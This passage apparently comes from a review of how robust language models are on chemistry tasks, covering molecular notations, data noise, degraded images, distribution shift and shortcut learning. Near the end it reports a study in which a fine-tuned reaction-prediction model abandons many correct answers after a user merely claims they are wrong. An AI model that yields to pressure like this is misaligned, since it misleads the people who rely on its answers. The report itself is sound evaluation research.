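Yan and colleagues also asked general models, from GPT-4 to o3-mini, to predict the products of 300 chemical reactions, giving the starting materials once as SMILES strings and once as IUPAC names. After the correction for chance, no model gave the same product for both notations more than 1% of the time. These models are now old, and the task makes agreement unlikely, because a model that rarely finds the right product has many wrong ones to choose from.

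GPT-5 was much more consistent on an easier task. Runcie and colleagues asked it to count the bonds on the shortest path between two halogen atoms in 2,919 molecules. It was right for 92.2% of the molecules when they were written as SMILES strings and 82.7% when they were written as IUPAC names. Depending on how much the errors overlapped, between 9.5% and 25.1% of the molecules got a right answer in one notation and a wrong answer in the other. At least 74.9% therefore got the right answer in both.

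Models are sometimes more accurate with IUPAC names and sometimes with SMILES strings. In ChemDIRT, Kale-Chem was 27.3 percentage points more accurate with names at judging whether two inputs were the same molecule, and Mistral was 16.3 points more accurate with names at counting rings. Llama 2 was 13.3 points more accurate with SMILES at comparing the similarity of molecules. Inae and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the effect, so the gaps aren't typical. Replacing SMILES with drawings of the molecules can make a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted 49.7% of reaction products exactly from SMILES but 11.2% from drawings.

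Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, found that the best notation depended on the question. They asked seven open-weight models about 896 approved drugs, identifying each by its common name, IUPAC name or SMILES string. These are the results for two of the models.

| Question and model | Common name | IUPAC name | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the drug treat? (ChemDFM-v2.0-14B) | 38.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
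| What does the drug treat? (Qwen2-72B) | 43.5% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? (ChemDFM-v2.0-14B) | 76.7% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? (Qwen2-72B) | 71.0% | 88.6% | 84.3% |

All seven models answered the medical question better when given the drug's common name, and the structural question better when given its SMILES string. A likely reason is that medical texts refer to drugs by their common names, while a SMILES string explicitly encodes the rings.

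Failure to recognise the molecule does not fully explain the gap. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B could write the correct common names of 62 drugs from their SMILES strings. It gave the correct medical use for 40.3% of these drugs when given the name, but for only 3.2% when given the SMILES string. Even when the model could give a drug's use from its name, it usually did not combine this with its ability to work out the name from the SMILES string.

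Even within SMILES, the order of the atoms affects how well models perform. Raja and colleagues tested 16 models with nine notations on eight tasks. Canonical SMILES, in which a program always picks the same path through a molecule, was best or tied for best 66 times. SMILES with a random path was best or tied for best 38 times, although it describes the same atoms and bonds. *MolecularIQ* (2026) also found that random paths consistently lowered accuracy, as did changing the numbers that mark where a ring closes. Those numbers are arbitrary labels, so the drop in accuracy suggests that models often memorise common patterns instead of working out the structure.

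CML, a long format that lists every atom and bond, had the best total, 81. GPT-5.4 Mini counted hydrogen-bonding features correctly 98% of the time with CML and 81% with SMILES. For matching molecules to written descriptions, IUPAC names gave the best or tied-for-best results in all 16 models.

Specialised training can make a model more dependent on one notation. ChemDFM-v2.0, which builds on Qwen2.5-14B, matched descriptions to SMILES strings with 72% accuracy, up from 27% for the original model. But it scored close to zero when asked to write molecules in CML or InChI, and was worse than the original model at estimating properties from these formats. A benchmark that uses only SMILES would not detect these weaknesses.

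None of these tests covers the largest models released in 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

### Converting to one standard form

The simplest protection against variation in SMILES is to convert every string to canonical form before giving it to the model. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) explains that this fixes the path through the molecule, so each molecule has exactly one string. OCC and CCO then become the same input, and any difference between the answers must have another cause. Chemistry programs differ in their canonical forms, so a methods section should name the program and its version.

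Ordinary software can also turn most IUPAC names into structures by fixed rules. Language models are less reliable at this, and in tests by Runcie and colleagues, GPT-5 converted only 43.7% of IUPAC names into the correct SMILES.

The standard form has to suit the question. If a laboratory converted every drug name to SMILES before asking Qwen2-72B what the drug treats, the answers would no longer depend on which name colleagues had used for the drug, but fewer than 1% would be right.

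Giving a model both the name and the SMILES string can avoid this trade-off. When Saadi and Wang added the common name to the SMILES string, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B's accuracy on the medical question rose from 2.1% to 36.3%, nearly the 38.6% it reached with the name alone. Across six models, adding the name recovered 91.8% to 99.4% of the accuracy lost by using SMILES alone. The name must be correct, however, because when the name and the SMILES string belonged to different drugs, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B identified the drug by the name 85.5% of the time.

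Another option is to list the atoms and bonds explicitly, as in MolJSON, a format designed by Runcie and colleagues. Switching from SMILES to MolJSON raised GPT-5's accuracy on the shortest-path task from 92.2% to 98.5%. When GPT-5 had to write a molecule that met a set of constraints, it succeeded 95.3% of the time in MolJSON and 64.0% in SMILES.

### Training on several notations

Training can teach a model that different strings describe the same molecule, but this may not generalize to new molecules. In *MolReps*, Deng and Morris (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to convert between ten representations of 200 molecules. On new questions about those molecules, the share of correct structures rose from 4.01% to 75.13%. On 20 molecules the model had not seen, it fell from 3.86% to 3.09%.

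The model did learn to write valid strings for the unseen molecules more often, as their share rose from 20.35% to 58.12%. Deng and Morris define the share of correct structures as a share of valid answers. If they calculated it that way, the share of all questions answered correctly rose only from about 0.8% to 1.8%. The training set had only 200 molecules, and a larger one might teach rules that apply more widely.

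Varying only the SMILES strings is a more modest change. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) gave a model several SMILES strings for each molecule and divided the standard deviation of its predictions by their mean. Adding random SMILES strings to the training data consistently reduced this ratio without making the predictions less accurate. The benefit may depend on the stage of training. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) varied the strings during the first, general stage, which used about 12 million molecules, and the model became only slightly more robust.

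Yan and colleagues tried to train for consistency directly. During training, they added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ when the input is a SMILES string and $Q(y)$ is its probability when the input is the IUPAC name, the divergence is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

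The divergence is zero if the model gives the same probabilities for both notations. If it answers "toxic" with a probability of 70% for the SMILES string and 50% for the name, the divergence is 0.08. Swapping the two sets of probabilities can change the result, so the penalty uses both orders.

On a test about side effects, the penalty raised a small GPT-2 model's agreement between notations from 61.3% to 77.7%. Its accuracy stayed at 55.7% with SMILES and rose from 62.0% to 65.7% with names. In the reaction tasks, the models also more often gave the same wrong answer for both notations. Agreement between notations is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, especially if the model was trained to agree.

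### Averaging over prompts

ChemDIRT reports the average score over four prompts, which is fairer than relying on one, but four may still be too few. If the prompts are a random sample of reasonable wordings, GPT-5.6 Luna's average on ClinTox has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, after a correction for the small sample. Reducing that error to 5 points would take nearly 40 prompts.

Averaging scores makes a benchmark steadier but doesn't help a scientist label one compound. The scientist could instead ask about the compound in several wordings and take the majority answer. Inae and colleagues didn't test this, but their figures suggest it would work better for some models than others. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores imply that it got between about 70% and 90% with three prompts and 24% with the fourth, so the three would usually outvote the fourth. Llama 3's prompts split two against two,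 so a vote would be tied on most compounds.

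## How does noise in the data change the answers?

Errors in scientific data, or noise, can change the facts a model is given, whereas rewording a question leaves them intact. A scanned table can lose a decimal point, a photographed spectrum can be blurred, and every measurement has some uncertainty. At least four kinds of noise can affect a model's input, and each calls for a different response.

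| Kind of noise | Example | What a sound answer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and scanning errors | "activaton energy", or 3.2 eV scanned as 32 eV | Stay the same if the intended text is clear, and flag a value that looks wrong |
| Irrelevant or misleading text | A remark about the weather, or a sentence about another crystal | Ignore the remark, and point out that the sentence conflicts with the rest |
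| Degraded figures | A blurred drawing of a molecule | Stay the same while the details are readable, and say so when they aren't |
| Measurement error in numbers | A thermometer that reads 1 K too high | Move by the amount that the science predicts |

Training data can also contain errors. The review *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (2025) distinguishes between measurement noise, sampling noise (from a limited or biased choice of materials), and label noise (wrong labels on the training examples). A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on its own measurements may have all three.

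### How far should an answer move?

Chemistry offers a case where the right amount of movement is known. The Arrhenius equation gives the rate constant $k$ of a reaction, which measures how fast the reaction runs:

$$k = A e^{-E_a/(RT)}$$

Here $A$ is a constant for the reaction, $E_a$ is the activation energy (roughly, the energy that molecules need before they can react), $R$ is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. If the temperature changes by a small amount $\Delta T$, the relative change in the rate is about

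$$\frac{\Delta k}{k} \approx \frac{E_a}{RT} \cdot \frac{\Delta T}{T}$$

For a reaction with an activation energy of 50 kJ/mol at 300 K, the activation energy divided by RT is about 20. An error of 1 K is 1/300 of the temperature, so it changes the rate by about 20/300, or 7%. A model that predicts no change in the rate for a 1 K change in temperature, or a change of 50%, is wrong.

How much an answer should change depends on which input contains the error and on the conditions. At 600 K, a 1 K error in temperature changes the rate by 1.7%. At 300 K, an error of 1 kJ/mol in the activation energy, 2% of its value, lowers the rate by 33% or raises it by 49%. A blanket rule that small errors should change an answer by less than 10% would therefore reject some correct predictions.

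A tester can give a model the same problem at 300 K and 301 K and compare the change in its answers with the change predicted by the equation for the rate constant. Rounding may hide the change. If the rate constant rises from 4.0 to 4.3 and the model gives only one digit, both answers are 4. A step of 10 K avoids this because the rate constant should nearly double.

### Typing errors

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) measured the effect of typing errors on four models, including BERT and RoBERTa. When sorting questions by type, RoBERTa scored 93.1 on clean text. Its score fell to 79.2 when a word contained an extra letter, 76.3 when a letter was replaced by a neighbouring one on the keyboard, and 60.5 when the text contained common misspellings. All four models date from 2018 or 2019, so these figures don't apply to current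 models.

They also inserted or removed the word "not" to test whether the models' answers changed with the meaning, so their tests covered both aspects of robustness.

Typing errors in numbers are harder to repair than those in words. A reader can restore "Prime Monister" to "Prime Minister", but a slip from 3 to 4 turns 300 K into 400 K, which is also a plausible temperature. In the example above, this slip would raise the rate about 150-fold. A model can't detect the error from the number alone, but if the prompt also describes the reaction as running at room temperature, a sound answer would point out the conflict.

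### Irrelevant and misleading text

Wang and colleagues, whose study appeared in the journal *Digital Discovery* in 2025, tested several kinds of noise in materials science. They used three datasets:

- 113 multiple-choice questions written for a first-year university course
- 312 steel compositions with their yield strengths (the stress at which a steel begins to deform permanently)
- 10,047 written descriptions of crystals with their band gaps

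They altered the multiple-choice questions in five ways and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two of the changes, replacing words with synonyms and reordering sentences, were harmless rewording. The table shows the effects of the other three.

| Change to the question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text unrelated to materials science | Slightly worse on easy questions | Generally the same or better | Generally the same or better |
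| Added facts and numbers from materials science | Much worse, the largest drop of the five | Moderately worse on hard questions | Slightly worse on medium and hard questions |
| Mixed and converted units | Worse | Worse, and below 80% even on easy questions | Worse, the largest drop of the five |

DeepSeek-R1 was the most robust, and its accuracy often stayed above 90%. Relevant but unnecessary facts did more harm than unrelated text, probably because they are easier to mistake for part of the problem.

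Small differences in these results may be due to chance. Only 34 of the questions were hard, so each one is worth 2.9 percentage points of the score on hard questions. GPT-4 graded the answers and was just over 95% accurate in a manual check, so grading errors could also account for some of the smaller drops.

For the crystal descriptions, Wang and colleagues tested LLM-Prop, the specialised band gap model.

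| Description given to LLM-Prop | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.286 eV |
| With irrelevant text added | 0.287 eV |
| With the sentences shuffled | 0.323 eV |
| With one sentence from another crystal's description added | 0.398 eV |

Irrelevant text had almost no effect on LLM-Prop's predictions, but a single misleading sentence in a crystal's description raised the error by 39%. A careful chemist might also struggle with that description, because it mixes facts about two crystals. But LLM-Prop can only return a number, so it can't report the contradiction as a chemist could.

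None of these tests changed a measured value by a realistic error. Such a change couldn't have affected LLM-Prop's output, because LLM-Prop doesn't use the numbers in a description.

### Repeated outputs and shortened descriptions

The mode collapse described earlier occurred with the steel dataset. For each steel, Wang and colleagues ranked the other steels by how similar their compositions were to it. They then chose the most similar steels, the least similar or a random selection as worked examples for the prompt.

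Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept predicting the same few strengths with the 25 least similar steels. With the 25 most similar steels, its predictions varied much more and its average error was 80.5 megapascals. The best conventional machine-learning program had an error of 79.9 megapascals after training on 80% of the dataset, but it was tested differently.

The language models did more than average the examples. They all became more accurate with more examples, while a simple program that predicts the average strength of the most similar steels became less accurate as it included more of them, because each additional steel was less similar.

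Wang and colleagues suggest using repeated outputs as a warning sign. If a model predicts the same strength for many different steels, the laboratory should measure some of them instead of relying on the prediction.

Wang and colleagues shortened the crystal descriptions given to LLM-Prop, keeping between 10% and 100% of the sentences, starting from the beginning, from the end, from both ends or at random. With only 10% of the sentences, starting from the beginning gave the largest error, and some of the other methods did nearly twice as well. This was unexpected because starting from the beginning keeps the original order, which LLM-Prop was trained on. Keeping sentences from both ends gave the lowest error when between 40% and 70% of the text remained.

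They describe this as performance recovering under train/test mismatch, meaning the model did better on text unlike its training data. A simpler explanation is that the mismatch itself didn't help, and that keeping only the opening sentences removes the most useful text because they contain little information about the band gap. With the full text, shuffling the sentences raised the error by 12.9%, and reordering them to start from both ends raised it by 5.8%.

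The general models in these noise tests date from June 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with current models. DeepSeek-R1's strong results suggest that newer reasoning models would handle irrelevant text better, but those results don't show how such models respond to measurement error.

### Degraded figures

Many scientific data exist only as images, such as drawings of molecules in old papers. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, tested seven models that accept both images and text. They used multiple-choice questions from two chemistry datasets and one mathematics dataset, and corrupted the images in four ways at four levels of severity:

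- blurring
- reducing the contrast to between 90% and 30% of the original
- rotating the image by 5 to 20 degrees
- cropping the image around its centre

In a separate test, they removed more and more of each image from the top, bottom, left or right.

Their main score, the Robustness Corruption Index, averages four signs of damage:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{1}{4}\left(D_{\text{acc}} + D_{\text{cal}} + D_{\text{ent}} + D_{\text{fail}}\right)$$

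- $D_{\text{acc}}$ is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses.
- $D_{\text{cal}}$ is the change in how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.
- $D_{\text{ent}}$ is the relative fall in the entropy of its answers across the whole test.
- $D_{\text{fail}}$ measures how often right answers become wrong, weighted by the type of failure.

The index leaves out the second term for models that don't report their confidence. A lower index means greater robustness. The third term can detect a model that starts answering "A" to everything when the images become blurred.

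These are the results on ScienceQA-Chemistry, the easier of the two chemistry datasets.

| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images | Cropped from one side | Mean index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 42.8% | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.3% | 0.073 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 70.0% | 0.100 |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7% | 73.7% | 42.5% | 0.114 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 46.9% | 0.182 |
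| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% | 0.195 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 68.7% | 0.348 |

ChemVLM-8B, the only model specialised in chemistry, had no clear advantage. It lost 3.9 percentage points under corruption, while InternVL2.5-8B, a general model of similar size, lost 1.1. Judging by the scores, most models probably answered 94 questions, so the two losses differ by about three questions, which doesn't show that specialisation makes a model less robust. Rehman and Shafique suggest that training on chemistry improves chemical reasoning more than the ability to read poor images.

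The index can be hard to interpret. LLaVA had the same average accuracy with clean and corrupted images, but a worse index than GPT-4.1, whose accuracy fell by almost 5 points. Retained accuracy is also misleading for LLaVA, because corrupting the image has little effect on the accuracy of a model that makes little use of it.

Claude's results are hard to explain by image quality. Its accuracy fell by 15 points when images were corrupted but rose by 10 points when parts of them were missing. On the harder chemistry dataset, MMJEE, it scored 0% with clean images and 13.6% with images cropped from one side. Rehman and Shafique got 0% again when they repeated the runs. They reject implementation error as the cause and leave the question open.

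MMJEE provides little evidence about any model's robustness. Judging from the scores, it had only 46 questions, and the best models answered 10 of them correctly with clean images. Five of the seven models scored higher with corrupted images than with clean ones. When accuracy is this low, lucky guesses can easily outweigh the effect of corrupting the images.

Cropping also removes information that no model could recover. In one question, a model had to compare the acid strengths of four molecules. It answered correctly while most of the drawing remained. When most of it was gone, the model treated the remaining parts as complete and switched to a wrong answer. Saying that the image was incomplete would have been reasonable, but it would earn no credit on a multiple-choice test. About 3,400 of the roughly 26,000 failures that Rehman and Shafique classified involved missing or hidden answer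 labels, and these failures are weak evidence of how well a model understands chemistry.

### Measurement error in physical units

When a test uses noise in physical units, a chemist can compare it with the known error of an instrument or calculation. A blur level in an image test is harder to apply because it is hard to relate to a laboratory's own scanner.

In *DiSE*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such units to test a model that works out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The model, also called DiSE and not a language model, represents a molecule as a network of atoms. It starts with random bonds and corrects them over 500 steps. Its main inputs come from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. The position of each signal, called the chemical shift, depends on the atom's surroundings. Chemists measure it in parts per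 million (ppm).

The test used experimental shifts for 45 molecules. Chen and colleagues added a random error, drawn uniformly from a fixed range, to each shift. They used wider ranges for carbon than for hydrogen because carbon shifts are more spread out.

| Largest error (carbon / hydrogen) | Correct structure ranked first | Correct structure in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
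| 1 ppm / 0.1 ppm | 39 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| 3 ppm / 0.5 ppm | 39 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| 5 ppm / 1 ppm | 37 of 45 | 42 of 45 |

Errors of up to 3 ppm for carbon and 0.5 ppm for hydrogen did no visible harm. The researchers conclude that small errors improve the results, but the improvement is a single molecule, and the tests with and without noise used different numbers of runs.

Unlike in the reaction rate example, the answer here should stay the same when the noise is small, because a small error in a measured shift doesn't change the molecule's structure. The answer should become uncertain only when the noise is large enough to make two candidate structures fit the data equally well.

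The test added no noise to other important inputs. DiSE also uses two-dimensional spectra, which show the hydrogens attached to each carbon and the carbons next to it. Chen and colleagues reconstructed these spectra from the shifts and the known structures, so the connections between atoms were always correct. In a separate test on small molecules, adding the spectrum that links hydrogens to carbons raised the share of correct first guesses from 34.9% to 80.7%. Real two-dimensional spectra can have missing or overlapping signals, which may reduce accuracy more than a 1 ppm error in a shift.

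Measurement error can also mislead a model that is trying to infer a law from data. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, asked models to work out the forces in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. The models placed particles, observed their noisy paths and wrote an explanation, which another language model graded. In a world with two particles, the explanation scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell sharply once the noise exceeded 20% of the variation in the paths, but Claude's scores stayed high even at 50% in a world with 26 particles.

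Much of this difference may come from the amount of data. If every particle were equally informative, averaging over 26 instead of 2 would make the random error 3.6 times smaller. Claude's choice of experiments also seems to have helped, since in the logs it recognised the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect. Wiemann and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, NewtonBench, on which performance halved under minimal noise. A benchmark score from clean data may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model handles real measurements.

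The measured effect of noise also depends on how strictly the test scores an answer. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that proposes and tests scientific hypotheses, including networks of genes that switch one another on or off. As the noise increased, the share of networks that were entirely correct fell sharply, while the score for individual links fell slowly. Part of this difference is arithmetic. If a network had 20 links and each had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole network would be correct only 36% of the time. At 90% per link, the figure would be 12%.

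### Which remedies have been tested?

Restricting the search to plausible answers appears to help when data are noisy. On all three benchmarks tested, *LLM-AutoSciLab* correctly recovered more laws and networks than competing methods as noise increased. The paper attributes this to scientific knowledge that limits the search to physically plausible structures, but its system differs from the others in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

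Better examples reduced mode collapse in the steel predictions. Choosing them required only a ranking by composition, but the laboratory must already have measurements of similar steels. Wang and colleagues also found that a prompt telling the model to act as an expert and reason step by step improved accuracy on most questions. They left this prompt out of the noise tests, so its effect on robustness is unknown. They also didn't test using ordinary software to convert all units before writing the prompt, although this would remove the change that most affected GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

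To handle measurement error, *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* recommends statistical models that estimate the noise and attach a confidence level to each prediction. One example is Gaussian process regression, which predicts a range of likely values instead of a single number. A laboratory could use such a model alongside a language model and look for answers from the language model that fall outside the range.

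A laboratory can also measure how an input error affects a language model's answer. Suppose the temperature in the Arrhenius example is 300 K with a standard deviation of 1 K. The laboratory could draw 100 temperatures from this distribution, ask the model for the rate at each one and calculate the spread of the answers. It would also need to repeat the prompt at exactly 300 K to measure the ordinary variation between runs. If the two sources are independent, the part due to temperature is

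$$s_{\text{temperature}} = \sqrt{s_{\text{total}}^2 - s_{\text{repeat}}^2}$$

If the answers vary by 8.6% in total and by 5% when the prompt stays the same, the temperature error accounts for 7%, as the equation predicts. A result near zero would mean that the temperature had almost no effect on the answers, and a result of 50% would mean that it had too large an effect. Without an equation, this method still gives the size of the effect, but the laboratory would need repeated experiments to judge whether that size is right.

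## Do models hold up on unfamiliar substances, instruments and laboratories?

Averaging over many samples partly cancels random measurement errors, but it doesn't correct an instrument that reads everything slightly too high. Every sample then differs from the training data in the same way. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. New families of substances, new laboratories and the passage of time can also cause it, and the most common way of testing a model does not reveal it.

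### What a random split hides

Researchers commonly hold out a random part of a dataset, often a fifth, train the model on the rest and measure its accuracy on the held-out part. This works well if the entries are unrelated, but scientific data tend to come in clusters. For example, a group that makes one new crystal often makes ten variants of it.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 crystals in 100 families of ten. Band gaps have a standard deviation of 1 eV between families but only 0.1 eV within a family. If a tester holds out a random 20% of the crystals, the chance that a given test crystal has no relative in the training set is about one in two million (0.2⁹). A program that copied a relative's band gap would have a typical error of 0.14 eV. If the tester instead held out 20 whole families, the program would have to copy from a different family, and its error would rise to about 1.4 eV.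 Only the second test shows that the program can't predict anything about a new family.

Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, lists several splits that researchers have developed to make tests harder. Each suits a different use.

| What the tester holds out | What the score then estimates |
|---|---|
| Random entries | Accuracy on substances much like those in the training data |
| Whole chemical families | Accuracy on new kinds of substance |
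| Whole laboratories or research groups | Accuracy on another group's samples and instruments |
| Everything after a certain date | Accuracy on future work |

Splitting data at random into training and test sets is fair if the model will only be used on substances similar to those it was trained on, but it makes the test much too easy for a model meant to find new materials. Holding out whole families of substances can also make the test too easy if those families resemble the ones in the training set. Jablonka cites a 2024 paper which reported that splitting by scaffold (a molecule's core structure) overestimates how well models pick out promising drug candidates.

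A language model's general training text may already contain the held-out data. A tester can hold out every perovskite from fine-tuning, but can't remove the perovskite papers that a hosted model was already trained on. Testing on data published after the model's training ended avoids this problem.

### Shortcut learning

A model can also do well on a random split by using a clue that has nothing to do with the science. This is called shortcut learning, and the model fails when the clue disappears. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people asking the questions.

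Jablonka tested whether the source of a measurement could serve as such a clue. Some research groups specialise in very stable or very efficient materials, so recognising a group's style of chemistry might be enough to guess the property. He used five datasets and trained three programs on each:

- The first predicted the property from chemical descriptors, numbers computed from a material's composition or structure.
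- The second predicted the authors, journal and year of the paper from the same descriptors.
- The third predicted the property from the second program's guesses alone.

If the third program does as well as the first, the benchmark can't show whether the first learned chemistry or only learned to recognise research groups.

One task was to say whether a perovskite solar cell was among the most efficient 10%. The program with only bibliographic guesses was 90.0% accurate, and the one with chemical descriptors 89.9%. But answering "no" every time would also score about 90%, as it would on the ClinTox toxicity questions. Jablonka's baseline guessed "yes" at random 10% of the time, which scores only about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) and makes both programs look better than they were.

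The same problem affects the test on metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. The chemical program scored 92.3% at picking out the most heat-stable 10%, and the bibliographic one scored 90.1%.

Two other datasets give better evidence of a shortcut. One records whether a MOF survives the removal of its solvent, and the other records what colour of light an organic emitter gives off. On both, guesses based on bibliographic data beat simple baselines but not the chemical program. For battery capacity, such guesses were no better than predicting the average every time. Shortcuts therefore depend on the dataset, so testers have to check each one separately.

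The success of a bibliographic program doesn't prove that the chemical program used a shortcut. If one laboratory makes only zirconium frameworks, guessing the laboratory is almost the same as detecting zirconium, which is real chemistry. Jablonka claims only that the benchmark can't distinguish the two explanations, and recommends splitting the data by research group and date to separate them. His programs were not language models, but a language model fine-tuned on the same data could learn to use the same clues.

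### Copying the answer from a similar molecule

*Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models can predict how a small change to a molecule affects its properties. The prompt left out the molecule's name and SMILES string. Instead, it gave a similar molecule and described the edit that turns one into the other, such as replacing a fluorine atom with hydrogen. The models therefore couldn't use the name or string to recall stored facts about the molecule, but they still had all the information about its structure. In a separate check, the four models rebuilt the hidden structure correctly in 86% to 100% of cases.

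Su and colleagues then added the similar molecule's known property to the prompt, clearly marked as belonging to that molecule. They compared pairs in which both molecules have the same property with pairs in which the edit changes it. Finally, they replaced the similar molecule's true property with a false one and counted how many predictions switched to match it.

These are the results for two of the six tasks, predicting whether a compound blocks the Alzheimer's-related enzyme (BACE) and whether it inhibits HIV.

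| Task and model | Ordinary question | Pair has the same property | Pair has different properties | Switched to the false property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE, Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.4% | 100% | 0% | 91.2% |
| BACE, GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 86.8% | 23.5% | 58.8% |
| BACE, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 76.5% | 30.9% | 43.4% |
| BACE, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 51.5% | 70.6% | 48.5% | 36.0% |
| HIV, Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.9% | 100% | 0% | 94.6% |
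| HIV, GPT-5.5 | 34.3% | 83.5% | 15.7% | 71.5% |
| HIV, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 73.6% | 33.9% | 44.6% |
| HIV, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 31.4% | 50.4% | 52.1% | 19.8% |

Claude scored 100% when the hidden molecule and its neighbour had the same property and 0% when they differed, which means that it gave every hidden molecule its neighbour's property. Across all six tasks, models did better on matching pairs in 22 of 24 combinations of model and task. When the prompt didn't include the neighbour's property, they did significantly better on matching pairs in only 10 of the 24.

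On the ordinary version of these two tasks, with the molecule's structure in the prompt, most of the models did no better than chance, so the fall from 100% to 0% is not a fall from good performance to bad. The test shows that when the models can't work out the answer, they copy a nearby one.

Copying the neighbour's property is also more reasonable than it looks in the table. Similar molecules usually have similar properties, so a chemist would give the neighbour some weight. Su and colleagues kept every BACE and HIV pair they found with different properties and sampled an equal number with the same property, so copying is exactly 50% accurate on these pairs, but it would be right more often in ordinary use. The mistake is ignoring the edit completely, because a chemist searching for better drugs mainly wants to know which small changes matter.

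The extra information clearly helped on another task. When GPT-5.5 predicted the yield of a chemical reaction from its ingredients, its average error was 48 percentage points, far worse than the 22 points it would have had by predicting the average yield every time. Adding the true yield of a similar reaction to the prompt reduced the error to 19 points, while adding a false yield for that reaction reduced it only to 33. A wrong entry in a laboratory's database could therefore mislead a model that uses it, even if the entry is for a different reaction.

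### A more accurate model that gives way more easily

Another study from October 2026 trained models to predict the products of reactions, then tested how easily a user could talk them out of a correct answer. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, started with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that got 1.2% of products right, and trained it in three stages:

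1. In distillation, the model learned from explanations of 40,000 reactions written by a stronger model, Kimi K3.
2. In the first stage of self-training, it generated its own answers and learned from those that were correct.
3. In the second, it learned to prefer a correct answer of its own to a similar but wrong one.

After each stage, they sent the model's answer back with a comment, whether or not the answer was right. The comments contained no chemistry, so ideally they would have had no effect. The table shows how many percentage points lower the model's accuracy was after these comments than after a neutral request to review the answer.

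| | After distillation | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first answer | 31.0% | 38.9% | 42.8% |
| Loss when told there may be an issue | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Loss when told an evaluator marked it wrong | 3.2 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Loss when told it is wrong | 3.7 | 4.1 | 9.2 |

The final model was the most accurate, but it also lost the most accuracy when told that its answer was wrong, falling from 41% to about 32%. Across the three stages, the model abandoned 3 to 6% of its correct answers after the neutral request, but 22 to 32% after being told it was wrong. It corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers after that comment. One possible reason is that the model was trained on single questions and answers, so a follow-up comment was unfamiliar. Aneesh and colleagues suggest that the model never learned when to revise an answer because the explanations it was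 trained on rarely showed revision. They trained each version only once. They also tested comments only on this small model, and a larger one might respond differently.

Self-training mostly made the model more consistent. Between the first and last stages, its accuracy on a single answer rose by about 13 points in these repeated tests, but the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4 points. Even with repeated attempts, it almost never found the product of reactions that form a heterocycle (a ring containing an atom other than carbon). Part of the gain also depends on the scoring. If an answer counts only when the model has closed its reasoning section, the gain from the last stage falls from 3.9 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance.

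The study didn't test unfamiliar chemistry, because it used the standard split of a set of 50,000 reactions from US patents. The dataset also contains a likely shortcut, since it often omits the substance that drives a reaction, and 28.8% of the test prompts list no reagents. Kimi K3 typically answered these prompts that no reaction would occur. Aneesh and colleagues count this as an error, though a chemist who took the prompt literally might agree with Kimi K3. The small model learned to fill in what was missing and overtook Kimi K3 by wide margins on reductions, oxidations and the removal of protecting groups.

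The researchers acknowledge that their models learned, in part, how the dataset records reactions. Since the training and test reactions are recorded the same way, the standard split can't show how much of the score depends on this. A laboratory that lists every reagent in its notebooks could find out by testing the models on its own reactions.

### Rare answers and extreme values

Even within one dataset, a model may have seen very little data like the case it is tested on. Venugopal and colleagues studied this with MatKG, a collection of facts extracted from the materials science literature. They turned the facts into questions such as "What are the key properties of BaTiO₃?", fine-tuned models on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The best model's first answer was right 68% of the time.

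When the test questions were sorted into five groups by how often the correct answer had appeared as an answer during fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily from the rarest group to the most common. How often the subject of the question had appeared made no visible difference. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was only 4 to 5% in every group, so the pattern came from fine-tuning rather than the models' earlier training.

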